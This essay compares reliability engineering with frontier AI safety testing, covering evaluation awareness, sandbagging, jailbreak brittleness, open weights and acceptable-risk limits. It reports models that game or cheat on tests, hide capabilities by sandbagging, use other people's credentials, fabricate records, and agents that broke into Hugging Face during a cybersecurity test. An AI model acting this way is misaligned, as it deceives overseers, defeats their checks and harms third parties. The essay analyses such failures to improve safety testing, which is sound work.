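Safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed knowledge of what causes accidents, while AI developers have benchmarks instead. A former ExxonMobil engineer makes this comparison in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the essay gives only its author's views.

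The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 is a good counterexample because it came from service experience rather than statistics. A broken wing was impossible to overlook, and each crash killed a limited number of people, so the industry could learn from crashes and keep operating.

AI developers have begun to collect experience of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

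Relying on a track record works better for common failures than for rare disasters, because a run of successes can hide a large risk, as it did with the Space Shuttle. AI models also differ from one another more than aircraft of the same type do, so one model's good record is weaker evidence about the next model.

Some failures may never come to light. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver may not discover until they need it. If one attacker has learned to defeat a safeguard, the failure stays hidden until somebody gets hurt. The essay also warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can turn an evident failure into a hidden one, because the training may reward better deception. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something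 worse. Similarly to the essay, METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

### Models that recognise a test

A beam bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) is a benchmark that measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is.

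AI models are quickly gaining the ability to recognize when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at noticing artificial data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools.

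Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, and 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

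In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports the opposite result for a different model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one test, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the test measured behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another result, that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness with a standard factor, because even the direction of the error varies.

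These studies concern how models tend to behave, whereas a capability buffer depends on what they can do. A model could hide what it can do by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as possible, whether a model does it on its own or because a person told it to. Sandbagging would undermine a buffer more seriously than ordinary measurement error. The scatter in steel samples does not depend on the limit an engineer will compare them with, but a model that knew the trigger could deliberately score just below it, however large the buffer.

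Researchers have one advantage over engineers here, because they can alter a model's internals during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations, the numbers it computes as it works, the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. The result is promising, but the researchers had created the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for. Outside testers may also lack access to a model's internals.

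Testers can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that would not assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining is the right response if the developer treats the missing verdict as a reason for caution, but it protects nobody if the developer goes ahead anyway.

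### Attackers who search for the weak point

People who want to misuse a model search for gaps in its safeguards, whereas the wind load on a bridge isn't aimed at its weakest bolt. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer halves the failure rate, the attacker needs 200 attempts for the same chance, and software can make the extra attempts with little effort.

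Security specialists deal with this by attacking their own systems first. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computation to search for failures in its models. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records. A search like this resembles a real attack more closely than a fixed list of questions does.

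Its main limit is that finding nothing shows only that those particular methods failed. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say AI developers also use the security term "red-teaming" loosely. A security red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas in AI the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers and then patching its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say these safeguards have repeatedly proved brittle, and Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, add that protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) tend to fail within days or minutes of release. A developer should therefore plan for its safeguards to fail sometimes and make sure it can detect misuse and cut off access.

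### Dangers that nobody listed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Business Standard reports that the agents had become focused on solving the test and tried to obtain information about it. The test itself caused the harm, before OpenAI had any result to compare with a threshold.

No capability buffer can prevent this, because the developer has to run the test to find out how close the model is to the trigger. Engineers have a similar problem with proof tests, which can break the equipment being tested, so they keep people away from the rig. A developer testing whether a model can break into computers should likewise assume beforehand that it can, and isolate the test accordingly.

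Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities also have gaps. Collman and colleagues, who also write for MIRI's series of personal essays, reviewed five frameworks, most of them from early 2025. Anthropic's framework said the company did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in the framework's commitments. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the objection applies to any list that omits a capability because it is poorly understood.

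Engineers' lists of possible failures can also be incomplete. Nobody checked the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for flutter, for example. Engineers improve their lists by investigating failures, as OpenAI did when it turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests. This works well as long as the first failure of each kind is survivable, but Collman and colleagues argue that with AI it might not be.

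They also point out that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one as well. This partly helps, because a trigger for one capability can serve as a rough alarm for others. But the developer has to respond by restricting the whole model, because blocking only questions about the listed danger leaves the unlisted one in place.

### Taking a model back

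The Air Force could ground every F-111 and test each aircraft before it flew again, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw every copy for testing and may not know who has them. Anyone with a copy can keep using it without monitoring and can train it further to weaken its safeguards.

A buffer has to last longer if the model's weights are public. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers. The buffer covers a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus some further training, and the developer has to write a new safety case once it runs out. If the weights were public, the new safety case might conclude that the model had become too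 dangerous, but nobody could withdraw it.

The buffer for published weights therefore has to last as long as people might use the model. If outside improvements raised a model's ability by a factor of 1.5 each year, a one-year buffer would have to be a factor of 1.5 and a five-year buffer a factor of 7.6. Defenders of open release can reply that gains will probably slow and that an old model adds little danger once attackers have better ones. Both may be true, but the developer has to be confident of them before release, because it can't reverse the decision afterwards.

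A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can restrict every copy far faster than a city can strengthen a bridge, so it can sometimes manage with a smaller buffer. It still has to notice the problem and be willing to interrupt its customers' work, and it loses this advantage if somebody steals the weights.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, and Khlaaf and Myers West want a similar public decision about AI. They also argue that general capability tests fall short of aviation certification, in which regulators check a particular design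 against requirements for its use. This comparison is most convincing for military and other safety-critical systems, the main subject of their paper, and less so for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single use to certify.

The MIRI essays also call for numbers. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks specified how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards. They want developers to publish an estimate even if it is a guess. For comparison, MIRI's reliability essay puts the highest single risk a well-run US refinery routinely accepts at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year.

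Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative and think developers use them to justify lower standards, while the MIRI writers consider extinction likely. Both groups object that developers decide how much risk to impose on everyone else without showing that the risk is acceptable. This shared objection is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on either view of existential risk.

Buhl and colleagues at GovAI make the best case for flexible judgement. They argue that detailed rules could lock in poor methods, because AI changes quickly and developers know more about their systems than regulators do. They would let developers choose how to assess and reduce risk, but require them to argue that the result is safe enough. They accept that reviewers may sometimes approve an inadequate argument. Numerical limits are also hard to use. Their sample safety case requires the chance of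 an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below 1 in 10 million a year, and no existing test could demonstrate a probability that low.

This is a good argument for letting developers choose their methods, but not the limit. In nuclear power, the plant's owner often writes the safety case and the regulator decides whether to approve it. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objectives when the law requires a safety case.

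Outside evaluators of AI have much less authority than a nuclear regulator. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.
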